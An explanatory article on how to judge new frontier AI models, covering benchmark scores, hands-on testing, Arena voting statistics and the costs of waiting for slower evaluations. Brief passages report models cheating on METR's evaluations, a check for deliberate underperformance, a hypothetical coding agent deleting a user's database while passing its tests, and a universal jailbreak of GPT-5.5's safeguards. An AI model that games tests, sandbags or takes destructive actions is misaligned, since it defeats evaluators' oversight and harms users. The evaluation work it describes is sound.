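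There is reason to be careful with this argument. Almost every score has risen over the past few years, so any two tests will appear closely linked when the comparison includes old and new models. The link is looser among models released at about the same time. In October, for example, no single model led on all nine of the Intelligence Index's tests.

The tests also resemble each other more than they resemble most work, because nearly all of them have answers that someone can check. Much of developers' recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts and works best when a computer can check the result. The common factor may therefore partly reflect skill at checkable tasks, which would fit METR's finding that models are weaker on tasks that need judgement.

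OpenAI's figures complicate that explanation. Its agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72% of technical questions, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and 29% of those that involved building environments to train and test them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis. Benchmarks cover programming better than any other field, and programming work is the easiest to check automatically, yet some of the lowest success rates were on programming tasks. The coding tasks may have been longer or more demanding than the others.

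Actual use is stronger evidence for the scores than the correlation between benchmarks. OpenAI's agents doubled their success on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months, while its models also improved on benchmarks. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the median use of Codex, its coding agent, grew 56-fold in its research department between November 2025 and June 2026, and 13-fold in its legal department. Heavy use does not prove good results, and these employees work for the company that makes Codex, but lawyers have no obvious reason to keep using a coding agent that wastes their time.

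In a small OpenAI survey that Infobae describes, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to help from a mid-career engineer using a 2024 model. In a more independent study, METR estimated that Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that extra spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

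### Large gaps, small gaps and particular jobs

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that benchmark scores can rank models but cannot measure the distance between them. Unlike a degree on a thermometer, a point on a benchmark does not always represent the same amount of change. One more point might reflect a trivial improvement or the difference between useless and useful. A higher score is some reason to think a model is better at the underlying skill, but a score twice as high does not mean the model is twice as useful.

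A model that scores much higher on a relevant test is usually more useful at work too. In METR's merge study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 21 more tasks than the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and maintainers would have accepted many more of its changes. A buyer who sees a gap that wide can reasonably expect the higher-scoring model to do better on similar work, even without knowing by how much.

A gap of a few points is weak evidence that one model will be more useful at work, even when the gap is too large to be luck. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost level on the tests, and a team choosing between them would have learned more from reading the code each model wrote. Differences that the tests don't measure, such as how easy the code is to maintain, can easily matter more than passing three more tests.

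Predicting success at a particular job from a score is the hardest of these inferences. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* (2026) calls using complex benchmarks to anticipate automation "fundamentally flawed", and gives as an example GDPval, a test that hundreds of experts helped build from realistic job tasks. Within one profession at OpenAI, success rates ran from 25% to 79% depending on the kind of task. A coding score is probably a fair guide for a team that needs small, well-specified fixes and reviews every change. It is a much poorer guide for a team that wants a model to decide what to build, and is hardly any use to a law firm or a hospital.

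## Why do some observers wait for hands-on testing, and how reliable is it?

Hands-on testing means judging a model by using it on one's own work or prompts, usually without a fixed scoring rule. A law firm that gets no help from a coding score, for example, can still try the model on its own documents. In a survey for *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of this practice, nicknamed "vibe-testing", 82% of respondents said they had tested models this way. Most often they tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. The respondents seem to have been mainly technical users, so the share among the general public is probably lower.

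Some commentators go further and hold back their verdict on a new model until they, or people they trust, have used it.

### The case for waiting

Simon Willison, who declined to say much about GPT-6 Astra on launch day, got access the next afternoon. He started with a test he gives every new model, asking it to write code that draws a pelican riding a bicycle. He ran it at five levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with those of three GPT-5.6 models. Astra's pelicans were much better, while the best one from GPT-5.6 Sol still looked to him like a bunch of abstract shapes. Later that month, Anthropic and OpenAI released three models within about an hour of each other. Willison gave his first impressions but warned that it would "take a while to get a good read" on them.

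Willison (2025) explained his doubts about launch scores in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. New models were beating each other on SWE-bench Verified by a few percentage points, and he could not tell what that meant for the problems he solves every day. He would rather see developers publish a prompt that failed on the old model and works on the new one.

Willison still uses other people's scores, especially before he has formed a view. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, he called Artificial Analysis's results the most interesting independent analysis he had seen so far (Willison, 2025).

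After OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade* that benchmarks "have never been less useful for telling us which models are best". He thinks they give a general sense of the field, but that choosing among the top few models requires using them, collecting reports from others who have, and working through the contradictions. After each major launch he publishes a long, sorted collection of users' reactions. When Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with strong scores but had not yet given him access, he wrote in *AI #188* that it was "far too early to say" what the model was. Yet his post on GPT-5.4 also reports results from ten outside tests and testers.

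In *Giving your AI a Job Interview*, Ethan Mollick, who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, argues that a company wouldn't hire a vice-president based on a school-leaving test, so it shouldn't choose the AI that will advise hundreds of employees that way either. He accepts that benchmarks, taken together, seem to measure some underlying ability. But the few good ones cover mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, and hardly any measure writing, business advice or empathy.

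All three use benchmarks and expect a model with much higher scores to be better. But they doubt that scores can settle the order of the leading models or show which one suits a particular person. The small, noisy gaps between leading models on the Intelligence Index support these doubts.

### What use can reveal

A benchmark task has to state what is required, or the marking would be unfair. People at work often leave things out of their requests, and a good colleague fills in the gaps. *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* (Kan, Nanos and Kruse, 2026) describes an example that the research firm SemiAnalysis came across in April. The firm asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to build a dashboard modelled on an existing one, which had a homepage with links to every tab. Opus made a homepage that looked identical, and GPT-5.5 left the homepage out.

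Kan and colleagues were sure that GPT-5.5 would have copied the homepage if asked. An automatic test would have needed that instruction to be fair, but the instruction would have removed the difficulty. The contents of the two dashboards, however, favored GPT-5.5. Its figures were much more accurate, while Opus invented many of its numbers and put Nvidia's chips in charts about Google's.

Users also notice when a model stops too early or does too much. Some SemiAnalysis engineers found GPT-5.5 too cautious about changing code, and learned to double-check its work whenever it described a change as a "narrow fix". Doing too much can be worse, and a benchmark may miss it. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes how a coding agent could delete the user's database and still pass a test that checks only whether its code is correct.

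Most tests also leave out the long-standing instructions that people bring to a model. A reviewer at Creator Economy had written detailed rules for producing a podcast, which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable had followed. GPT-6 Astra ignored some of them, even after the reviewer simplified the rules and removed contradictions. The reviewer had planned to use Astra for everything, but ended up keeping it for games, strategic thinking and one-off computer tasks.

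Some qualities appear only over a long session. A model can keep a limited amount of text in view, and after that it has to summarise or forget. Interconnects' *GPT 5.4 is a big step for Codex* reports that the reviewer never felt that limit in regular use. *A Split Verdict on Fable vs. Astra*, a comparison of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra by the technology publication Every, makes the related point that a model can produce impressive work and still be frustrating to work with, and that the stronger draft may come from the model that is harder to steer.

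A model's writing is hard to grade with an answer key, but a short exercise can reveal a lot about it. Mollick asked four models for a paragraph about a person holding their newborn child who is allowed only 47 more words in their life. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost count of the words. GPT-5 counted correctly but used elaborate metaphors, sometimes at the expense of the story.

Mollick also tested how models give advice by asking each one to rate a business idea ten times. The idea was a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, which he would have rated 2 out of 10 or lower. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models. Grok rated the idea highly, while GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 gave it lower ratings. There is no answer key for such a test, since people can reasonably disagree about a business idea. But a company that makes thousands of decisions with a model's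 help would still want to know if that model rates ideas three or four points higher than another.

### When users and scores disagreed

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, has the clearest gap between high scores and a cool reception. It led on Agents' Last Exam, and OpenAI reported that it more than doubled Claude Fable 5.2's pass rate on a test of legal assignments, at about a sixth of the cost. But most of the reactions Mowshowitz collected were negative. He summarized the model as having very high intelligence and very low wisdom. It solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

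Every has a team of about 30 people and tests models before release. It wrote that no one on the team loved GPT-6.2 Astra and that no one who tried it switched back to it. The model stopped too soon when asked to build a whole product, and Every called it "a real step back for writing". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* had described its writing as "more direct and specific". Both could be right, because OpenAI was writing about memos and other professional documents, and Every publishes essays and newsletters. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded at launch that the company had more work to do to make its models "nice to work with".

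People with hard, well-defined problems were much happier. One user said Astra had finished a mathematics project after two months of work with Claude Opus 5.5. Several others liked it as a subagent, with another company's model giving it narrow tasks and checking the results. This fits the scores quite well, since most benchmarks consist of problems like these.

Some of the disagreement may come from people judging the same behaviour differently. Astra did much better than any rival on one test of whether a model behaves properly in professional work, largely because it asked for permission before acting. A hospital would want that, but someone who had left a model to build an app overnight might well say it stopped too soon.

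Claude Opus 5 had a milder version of the problem in July. Its benchmark results roughly matched or slightly beat those of Claude Fable 5, at lower cost. Mowshowitz judged that it was not in the same class, and titled his review *Claude Opus 5 Is Highly Capable, But Is No Mythos*. The review quotes Adam Wolff, who announced that Opus 5 was available in Anthropic's coding tool and said in the same post that he used Fable for his bigger, longer projects.

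Users have also been more impressed by a model than one would expect from its scores. GPT-5.4 was virtually tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index, and Vals AI ranked it below Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Anthropic's flagship. It also scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex on OpenAI's own tests for dangerous abilities. Yet in a poll of Mowshowitz's followers, 40% of those who chose GPT for coding said they were switching to it because of GPT-5.4. He presumes that his followers favour Anthropic, which makes the result more striking, though people who have just switched may be more likely to answer such a poll.

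Of the several explanations Mowshowitz considered, the one he called plausible was that GPT-5.4 is essentially GPT-5.3-Codex turned into a general chat model. If so, the improvement would be that people could more easily use an ability that already existed.

GPT-6 Astra caused a similar argument in September, when Artificial Analysis scored it level with GPT-5.6 Sol. OODA Loop's *GPT-6 Astra and the Fourth Exponential* quoted a user who works with financial data and thought Astra "devastates" Claude Fable. Others were less sure. Latent Space reported that one user questioned the index and another estimated that Astra was only 5–10% better for general use. Artificial Analysis's revised index soon gave the enthusiasts only a little support, because the firm had chosen the new tests after seeing Astra's scores.

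Hands-on testing did better in robotics, where an outside benchmark confirmed what users had found. Astra's launch scores did not cover robots, but within weeks people had posted videos of it slicing cucumbers and stacking blocks with robot arms. It then briefly ranked first on RoboDojo, a robot-control benchmark, ahead of specialised models, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. However, one of the most popular videos came from an OpenAI employee, and Astra had to pause for seconds before each movement, which is too slow for most real work.

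### Judging the testers by the same standards

Most hands-on tests use only a few prompts. Suppose one model gives the better answer on 60% of the tasks a person cares about, which is a useful advantage. If that person tries five prompts, the worse model will still win most of them about 32% of the time. A person needs about 200 prompts for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, and hardly anyone tries that many in the week after a launch.

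In *I tested ChatGPT's new GPT-6.2 Astra with one prompt*, a Tom's Guide reviewer asked the model for a website to organise a family's calendar, meals and chores. She said she chose the task because OpenAI had advertised better website building as one of the model's improvements. The article is a fair demonstration that Astra can build such a site, but it can't show whether Astra does this better than other models, because she didn't give them the same prompt. A test based on the developer's announcement is also more likely to find a strength than a weakness.

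Using a model for longer helps less than one might expect. In November 2025, Willison spent a weekend using a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 for a serious programming job. The model did most of the work on 20 sets of changes to 39 files. When the preview ended on Sunday evening, he went back to the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 and continued the job at the same pace.

His work had been too easy to separate the models, so he did not conclude that they were equally good. He admitted that he no longer had enough tasks that the best models fail. This is the same problem as benchmark saturation, and it may also explain why Fox News' *ChatGPT's GPT-5.2 is here, and it feels rushed* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 behaved almost identically to GPT-5.1 in most tests. Either the new model was hardly better, or the testers' prompts could not have revealed an improvement.

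Users nearly always know which model they are using, and what they have read about it affects how they judge it. By the time most people could try GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president had welcomed the age of artificial general intelligence and the launch post had become the company's most popular ever, according to The Algorithmic Bridge. Someone excited by that news may credit a good answer to a breakthrough and blame a bad one on a clumsy prompt. High expectations can also lead to disappointment, so a model that people expected to be miraculous may get worse reviews than an equally good one that nobody was waiting for.

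Frequent launches make it harder to separate novelty from quality. The policy writer Dean Ball described an uncanny moment when GPT-5.4 sounded more like him than he did, and remarked that the last model to shock him had done so only a few weeks earlier. If each new model amazes people for a week, their amazement in that first week is poor evidence about which model is best.

### Who gets to test early

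The first hands-on reviews usually come from people the developer has chosen. Matt Shumer had GPT-5.4 for a week before its release and called it "the best model in the world, by far", adding that coding was "essentially solved". SemiAnalysis tried GPT-5.5 for several weeks in an OpenAI test programme. These testers had the advantage of more time with the models than anyone else who published in the first days.

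A developer tends to invite early testers who do the kind of work its model is good at, and it decides whom to quote. If it gives 20 firms early access and publishes praise from four, readers of the launch page can't tell whether the other 16 liked the model or went back to a rival's. Testers who value early access also have some reason to be kind, even if nobody mentions it.

Still, early testers do publish criticism. Shumer wrote that GPT-5.4 was far behind its rivals in visual design and kept stopping before finishing tasks. The SemiAnalysis team, which jokes about its reputation for promoting Claude, ended up using both companies' models. OpenAI gave Every early access to GPT-6.2 Astra, and Every's verdict was the most negative Mowshowitz had seen it give a frontier model. A harsh review from an invited tester therefore deserves extra weight, and so does praise from someone who normally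 prefers a competitor.

### Can people tell the difference when they don't know the model?

The best evidence on this comes from studies that had other aims. In METR's merge study, project maintainers did not know who had written each piece of code, but they still found clear differences in quality between models whose test scores were almost the same. OpenAI also used blind grading for GDPval, its test of realistic office work. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience set the tasks, and Mollick reports that the graders spent more than an hour on each question. They preferred different models for different jobs, such as ChatGPT as a sales manager and Claude as a financial adviser. So experts who look carefully can notice things that automatic tests miss, even when they do not know which model they are judging.

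Careful blind tests may also find little difference between models. *Opus 5 won the bake-off*, a trade brief by Ray and Scott, relays the results of a blind test of seven models on real work. Claude Opus 5 came first with 78 points, Claude Sonnet 5 had 77 and GPT-5.6 Sol had 76. The report is second-hand and deserves little weight, but if the figures are right, the winner's lead was too small to matter to most buyers.

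People's impressions of their own productivity are less trustworthy. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, AI tools slowed programmers down, but the programmers believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial compared AI with no AI, so it didn't measure how well people compare two models. But if people can misjudge whether a tool saves them any time, a reviewer's feeling that a new model is a little faster to work with is weak evidence that it is.

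People are perhaps better at noticing a sudden change in something they use every day. In the spring of 2026, many users accused Anthropic of secretly making Claude Opus 4.6 worse. Anthropic denied it, and several SemiAnalysis engineers wondered whether they were imagining things. On 23 April Anthropic disclosed three bugs, which had each lasted from several days to about five weeks and had affected nearly everyone who used Claude Code. The users were right that something was wrong but had guessed the wrong cause. Nobody counts the similar suspicions that turn out to be mistaken, so this case alone can't show how reliable such complaints are.

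### Preference voting

Arena turns hands-on testing into a measurement by collecting a very large number of votes from visitors, who compare two unnamed models at a time. Hiding the names removes the effect of reputation, and the number of votes makes up for how little each reviewer tests. Because each vote covers only two models, Arena then has to combine the votes into a ranking.

It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a rating R and assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between two ratings:

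chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The software finds the set of ratings that makes the actual votes most likely. Two models with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. If A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, the formula puts A about 100 points above B. If B also beats a third model, C, in 64 of 100 votes, B is about 100 points above C. A is then about 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A will win 76% of their contests, even if no visitor has ever compared the two.

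Ratings can make small preferences look large. A 20-point lead means that people prefer the leader's answer 53% of the time. It takes about 1,200 direct votes between the two models to shrink the margin of error to the size of that lead. A 5-point lead requires more than 18,000 votes.

Easy requests also shrink the measured differences between models. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* gives "what do you know about real estate" as a typical Arena prompt, which any modern model can answer. Suppose voters split evenly between models A and B on the 80% of requests that are easy, and A wins 90% of the votes on the rest. A would win 58% of all votes, which puts it 56 rating points ahead. On the hard requests alone, it would be more than 380 points ahead, so the overall rating would greatly understate A's advantage for someone with hard problems.

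Voters can still be swayed by a model's style when its name is hidden. If two models were equally capable but voters picked the one with longer answers 57% of the time, the rating formula would put that model about 50 points ahead. The Llama 4 episode suggests that such effects can be large, because the chattier version Meta had tuned for voters ranked far above the one it released, though the two versions may have differed in other ways too.

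Arena can correct for some of this with an option called style control, which adds the style of the answers to the calculation:

log-odds that A wins = 0.0058 × (R_A − R_B) + b × (difference in style)

The first part is the Bradley-Terry formula in another form. The second covers features such as answer length and the amount of formatting, and the software estimates b from all the votes. If voters prefer long answers whichever model writes them, the preference is reflected in b rather than in the ratings. When LMArena introduced the adjustment in August 2024, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

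It is debatable whether rankings should adjust for style, because a clear layout helps readers and an answer may be longer because it is more complete. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a company that will set its own format. The raw ranking is closer to what the site's visitors liked, though they used each model with a generic system prompt rather than in ChatGPT or Claude's own app. A vote on one exchange is also weak evidence of how well a model handles a three-hour collaboration.

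### Private task sets

A person or company can combine hands-on testing with benchmarking by keeping a fixed set of tasks from its own work and running every new model through them. Mollick has urged companies to do this since at least December 2024, when he asked, in a post that Willison reproduced, whether firms had people assigned to run each new model through "internal, validated, firm-specific benchmarks".

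Even reviewers known for their impressions run their own tests. The review index of Every's *Vibe Check* mentions a "Senior Engineer benchmark" and a set of writing tests, and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first in both. The newsletter writer Nate tested GPT-5.4 on his own suite and found it strong at quantitative modelling and file processing, but weak at writing and product judgement. Several users quoted by Mowshowitz praised the same model's writing. They may all be right about the kind of writing they do, which is the best reason to test models on one's own tasks.

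A researcher at Epoch AI built a small set of test tasks from his own work. One task was to rebuild an interactive web page for an economic model, and another was to move an article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and newsletter. He counted a task as completed only if he would want to use the result. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in AI agent, moved part of the article but handled the footnotes badly. He estimated a 10% chance that an AI would manage the whole job by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2028. Writing down the standard and the forecast in advance makes it harder to change the standard once an impressive new model arrives.

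The main drawback of hands-on testing is how much of experts' time it takes. If a company has 40 tasks and an expert needs an hour to judge each answer, comparing two models takes 80 hours, or two working weeks. Mollick expects firms to repeat this several times a year. A really thorough version takes even longer. In GDPval, each task took a human expert four to seven hours to complete before anyone could compare the results.

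Even then, 40 tasks can reliably show only large differences. Suppose two models get the same result on 30 of them and different results on the other ten. If the newer model wins eight of those ten, that could easily be luck, because two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 11% of the time. They would produce a split of nine to one or wider only about 2% of the time. Repeated runs help a little, and a company may act on weaker evidence than a scientist would accept.

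Willison, on a tip from Mollick, recommends collecting tasks that models fail, which helps keep a test set from becoming too easy. But models are inconsistent, so some of the failures will have been bad luck, and a new model can appear better than the old one when it isn't. If the old model has a 30% chance of passing each of 20 tasks that it once failed, an equally capable new model would pass about six of them, and the tester would see a jump from none to six. Testers can avoid this error by running the old model again alongside the new one.

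Private test tasks also have to stay private. Willison's pelican test began as a joke, but he has since spotted a pelican on a bicycle in OpenAI's launch video for developers. OpenAI plainly knows about the test, so a good pelican drawing is now somewhat weaker evidence than it was. A company can avoid this kind of publicity by not publishing its tasks, but like ARC Prize it still has to send them to the developer's servers, so it needs to check that the developer won't keep them or train on them.

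## What does waiting a few weeks gain, and what does it cost?

A company may need a week or two to test a new model properly on its own tasks, and the outside evidence improves in the meantime. Slower evaluators publish their results, the developer fixes faults, and many more people try the model and check earlier claims. But the developer may release the next version before the evidence on this one is complete.

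### How long the slower evaluations take

METR keeps a dated log of the time horizons it publishes, so anyone who knows a model's release date can work out how long readers waited for the result.

| Model | Released | METR's estimate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | Under three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | At launch | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | At least nine weeks |
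| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | Under three weeks |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 55 days |
| GPT-5.4 | Early March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | About five weeks |

Artificial Analysis, by contrast, published its index score for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the day Google released the model.

METR says its results are delayed because testing takes at least one to two weeks and because it has limited capacity, so it tends to prioritize models whose results will help it assess the risks of AI that acts on its own. Testing alone can hardly explain the eight weeks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the model probably spent much of that time waiting to be tested.

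Some models get no estimate, or none for a long time. METR's log update of 8 May 2026 listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. GPT-5.5 had been out for only 15 days, so METR may not have finished. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models.

METR's results for GPT-5 were not delayed because METR did its work during four weeks of early access. It also had time to produce more than a single number. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

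Early access doesn't guarantee a usable result, though. METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, about two weeks before general release, but cheating had kept it from reliably estimating the model's time horizon.

GPT-6 Astra is a better example of what a long wait can bring. Kinniment and colleagues covered it in their November update, which used longer tasks than METR's old set. According to Faisal's (2026) summary of the findings, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models, including Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that frontier models can complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

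METR could not use any of the AI evaluations that the models designed, but Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on that task, while every model from a year earlier was clearly below it. The new measurements are less exact in one way, because most of the human times are estimates.

The update appeared 78 days after Astra's release, although METR may have published an earlier figure for the model elsewhere.

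Other useful evidence arrives faster. Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work, and published the results within 18 days of GPT-6.2 Astra's release. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 lead its Capabilities Index. The tasks come from a single research group, so results might differ for another employer.

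Reviewers who collect other people's experiences also need time. Nine days after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that he had covered its model card but not yet its abilities. By the next weekly post he had reached a verdict, and was still using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work. He had been on holiday, but he also had many models to review. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight new models from four companies between 9 and 18 November. He had also not properly covered Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which had been getting very good reactions.

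### Faults and changes after launch

The product that people try on the first day may not work as the developer intended. At GPT-5's launch in August 2025, ChatGPT was supposed to choose automatically between a fast model and a slower one that reasons for longer. Sam Altman said the next day that this selection had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. Some of the disappointed early reviews therefore accurately described a temporary fault. A benchmark run through the API would not have shown this fault, because the tester chooses the model directly.

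Open-weight models add a further complication, because many companies run the same model on their own servers and some do it better than others. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's new open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, on several of these companies' services. It ran the 2025 AIME, a 30-question mathematics competition, 32 times on each.

*Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reproduced the results. The median score on six of the services was 93.3%, or 28 of 30 questions. It was 80% (24 questions) on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% (11 questions) on CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of models. The compression probably explains CompactifAI's score.

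Azure had mistakenly been running the model at medium reasoning effort even when Artificial Analysis asked for high. A Microsoft employee, Lucas Pickup, confirmed that the company had been using an old version of vLLM, a program for serving language models, which ignored the customer's choice of effort. Microsoft fixed this, and by 20 August Azure's median had risen to 93.3%.

Some differences remained after those few days. Amazon's median fell from 83.3% in the first results to 80% in the updated ones, a change of one question that could easily be chance. Google's service, new to the chart, scored 83.3%. A customer could therefore have chosen the right model and still gotten a version that performed worse than the published scores. OpenAI added a compatibility test to the model's public code so that hosting companies could check for such mistakes themselves.

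Waiting does not protect against faults that start long after launch. The three bugs that Anthropic confirmed in April 2026 affected people who had been using Claude Code happily for months. Someone who waited several weeks to try Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, could have tested it while the bugs were active and got a worse impression than people who started on the first day.

Prices also change, which affects launch-day judgements about value. TecAdmin reports that Google launched Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and that these prices doubled after the end of the month. Cost comparisons made at launch were therefore out of date within three weeks, although Google had announced the increase and a careful buyer could have allowed for it.

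### Failed replications and corrections

Wider access also lets people check the developer's claims. The best-known claims to fail such checks were about Reflection 70B, an open-weight model from the AI writing start-up HyperWrite. On 5 September 2024, HyperWrite's chief executive, Matt Shumer, called it "the world's top open-source model" and said it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

Other people immediately asked for the model's weights and tried to reproduce the scores, but couldn't. Five days after the announcement, Shumer wrote that he had got ahead of himself and apologised. Marina Danilevsky, an IBM researcher Davison interviewed for *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, thought the episode showed science working properly. She advised people not to believe what anyone says about their own model until a third party, ideally not a direct competitor, has verified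 it.

Waiting a week was enough to avoid a serious mistake about Reflection 70B. But its claimed scores were unusually easy to check, because the model was supposed to be open and the benchmarks were public. When a closed model's score depends on a private harness or an unreleased version, outsiders may never be able to reproduce the developer's test.

Evaluators also correct their own figures. On 20 February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. Eleven days later it fixed the mistake in its curve-fitting, and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, the figure that Lee reported in April. The first estimate was about a fifth too high, but the confidence interval was so wide that the correction should hardly have changed anybody's view of the model.

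Changes in method can matter more. ARC Prize began reporting ARC-AGI-3 results from a second harness about two months after it published GPT-5.6 Sol's very low score. By then, OpenAI had replaced Sol as its flagship model.

### How quickly models are replaced

A verdict on a frontier model is most useful while people are still deciding whether to adopt it, and that period has become short. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about seven weeks after GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol about eleven weeks after that, and GPT-6 Astra about eight weeks after Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. The average of these six intervals is about ten weeks.

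This table shows how much of GPT-6 Astra's 75 days had passed before each kind of evidence was available. Where a delay comes from another model, the table uses the same delay as an estimate for Astra.

| Evidence | Days after release | Share of the 75 days missed |
|---|---|---|
| Launch scores from Artificial Analysis and ARC Prize | 0 | None |
| Willison's first hands-on test | 1 | 1% |
| A METR estimate with no queue | 7 to 14, at best | 9% to 19% |
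| A verdict as slow as Mowshowitz's on GPT-6.2 Astra | 9 to 16 | 12% to 21% |
| A METR estimate as slow as GPT-5.4's | About 35 | 47% |
| A METR estimate as slow as Gemini 3.1 Pro's | 55 | 73% |
| METR's November update, which covered Astra | 78 | All |

The loss was even greater for GPT-5.4 itself. METR published its estimate about five weeks after the model's release, and GPT-5.5 replaced it as OpenAI's newest model 13 days later.

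Outsiders can't easily plan around the next release. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* suggested that Astra might be OpenAI's last major model for a while, because the company had decided in August to slow its development of frontier models. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* then reported that OpenAI had abandoned a planned GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Astra's successor still arrived in under eleven weeks.

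Late evidence still has some value because a company can keep selling a model after replacing it. Artificial Analysis now labels GPT-6 Astra as deprecated and recommends its successor, but it still tests the older model's speed every 18 hours. Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before November 2027, according to TecAdmin. A business that uses Fable 5.2 for a year will have plenty of time to use a careful evaluation that takes two months.

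Evidence about one version is also an imperfect guide to the next. According to IBTimes UK, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. Every found that the new model's writing was worse, although the benchmark result might have led a user who liked the old model's writing to expect an improvement.

### Decisions that can wait

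A company choosing its tools usually loses little by waiting, since its current model still works, and it may save money. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, no other model was close to it on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that a month later GPT-5.6 Sol was one point behind and cost $1.04 per index task, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5. Six of the ten highest-scoring models in mid-July had appeared since early June. But the same reasoning applies every month, so a company that always waits for the next release will never switch.

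How long to wait depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a better model would save a company $200 a day, and switching to the wrong one would cost $10,000 in repairs and lost work. Waiting two weeks gives up at most $2,800, so it is worthwhile if the extra evidence lowers the chance of a bad switch by more than 28 percentage points, and possibly by less, because the savings aren't certain. If undoing the switch would cost only $1,000, waiting two weeks could give up more than the mistake would cost, and the company should probably try the new model right away.

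Switching can mean paying for repairs even when the new model is better. Fable 5.2 returns an error if software forces it to use a particular tool, and Anthropic tells developers to leave out several settings that programmers commonly send to models. A company that replaced an older model with Fable 5.2 without testing could have broken a working product. It can reduce both kinds of cost by moving a few employees or a small share of its requests to the new model first, and it can learn how the model performs on its own work while it waits.

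An individual who pays for a chatbot has much less reason to wait, since going back to the old model usually takes a few clicks.

### Decisions that cannot wait

Waiting is riskier when the decision is whether a model is too dangerous to release, because people start using and misusing it on the first day. If testers find a fault in the safeguards three weeks later, an attacker may already have used it. The developer of a closed model can still repair the safeguards or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall open weights once people have downloaded them.

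Testers sometimes have very little time, as happened with GPT-5.5. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute found that the model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to stop ordinary users from getting that kind of help, but in six hours of expert testing the institute found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that would work for any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this, but the institute could not properly test the final version. The publication Transformer argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

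A few more days of testing before the launch would probably have shown whether the fix worked against the institute's attack. The same testing is much less useful after the launch, because the public is exposed while it runs.

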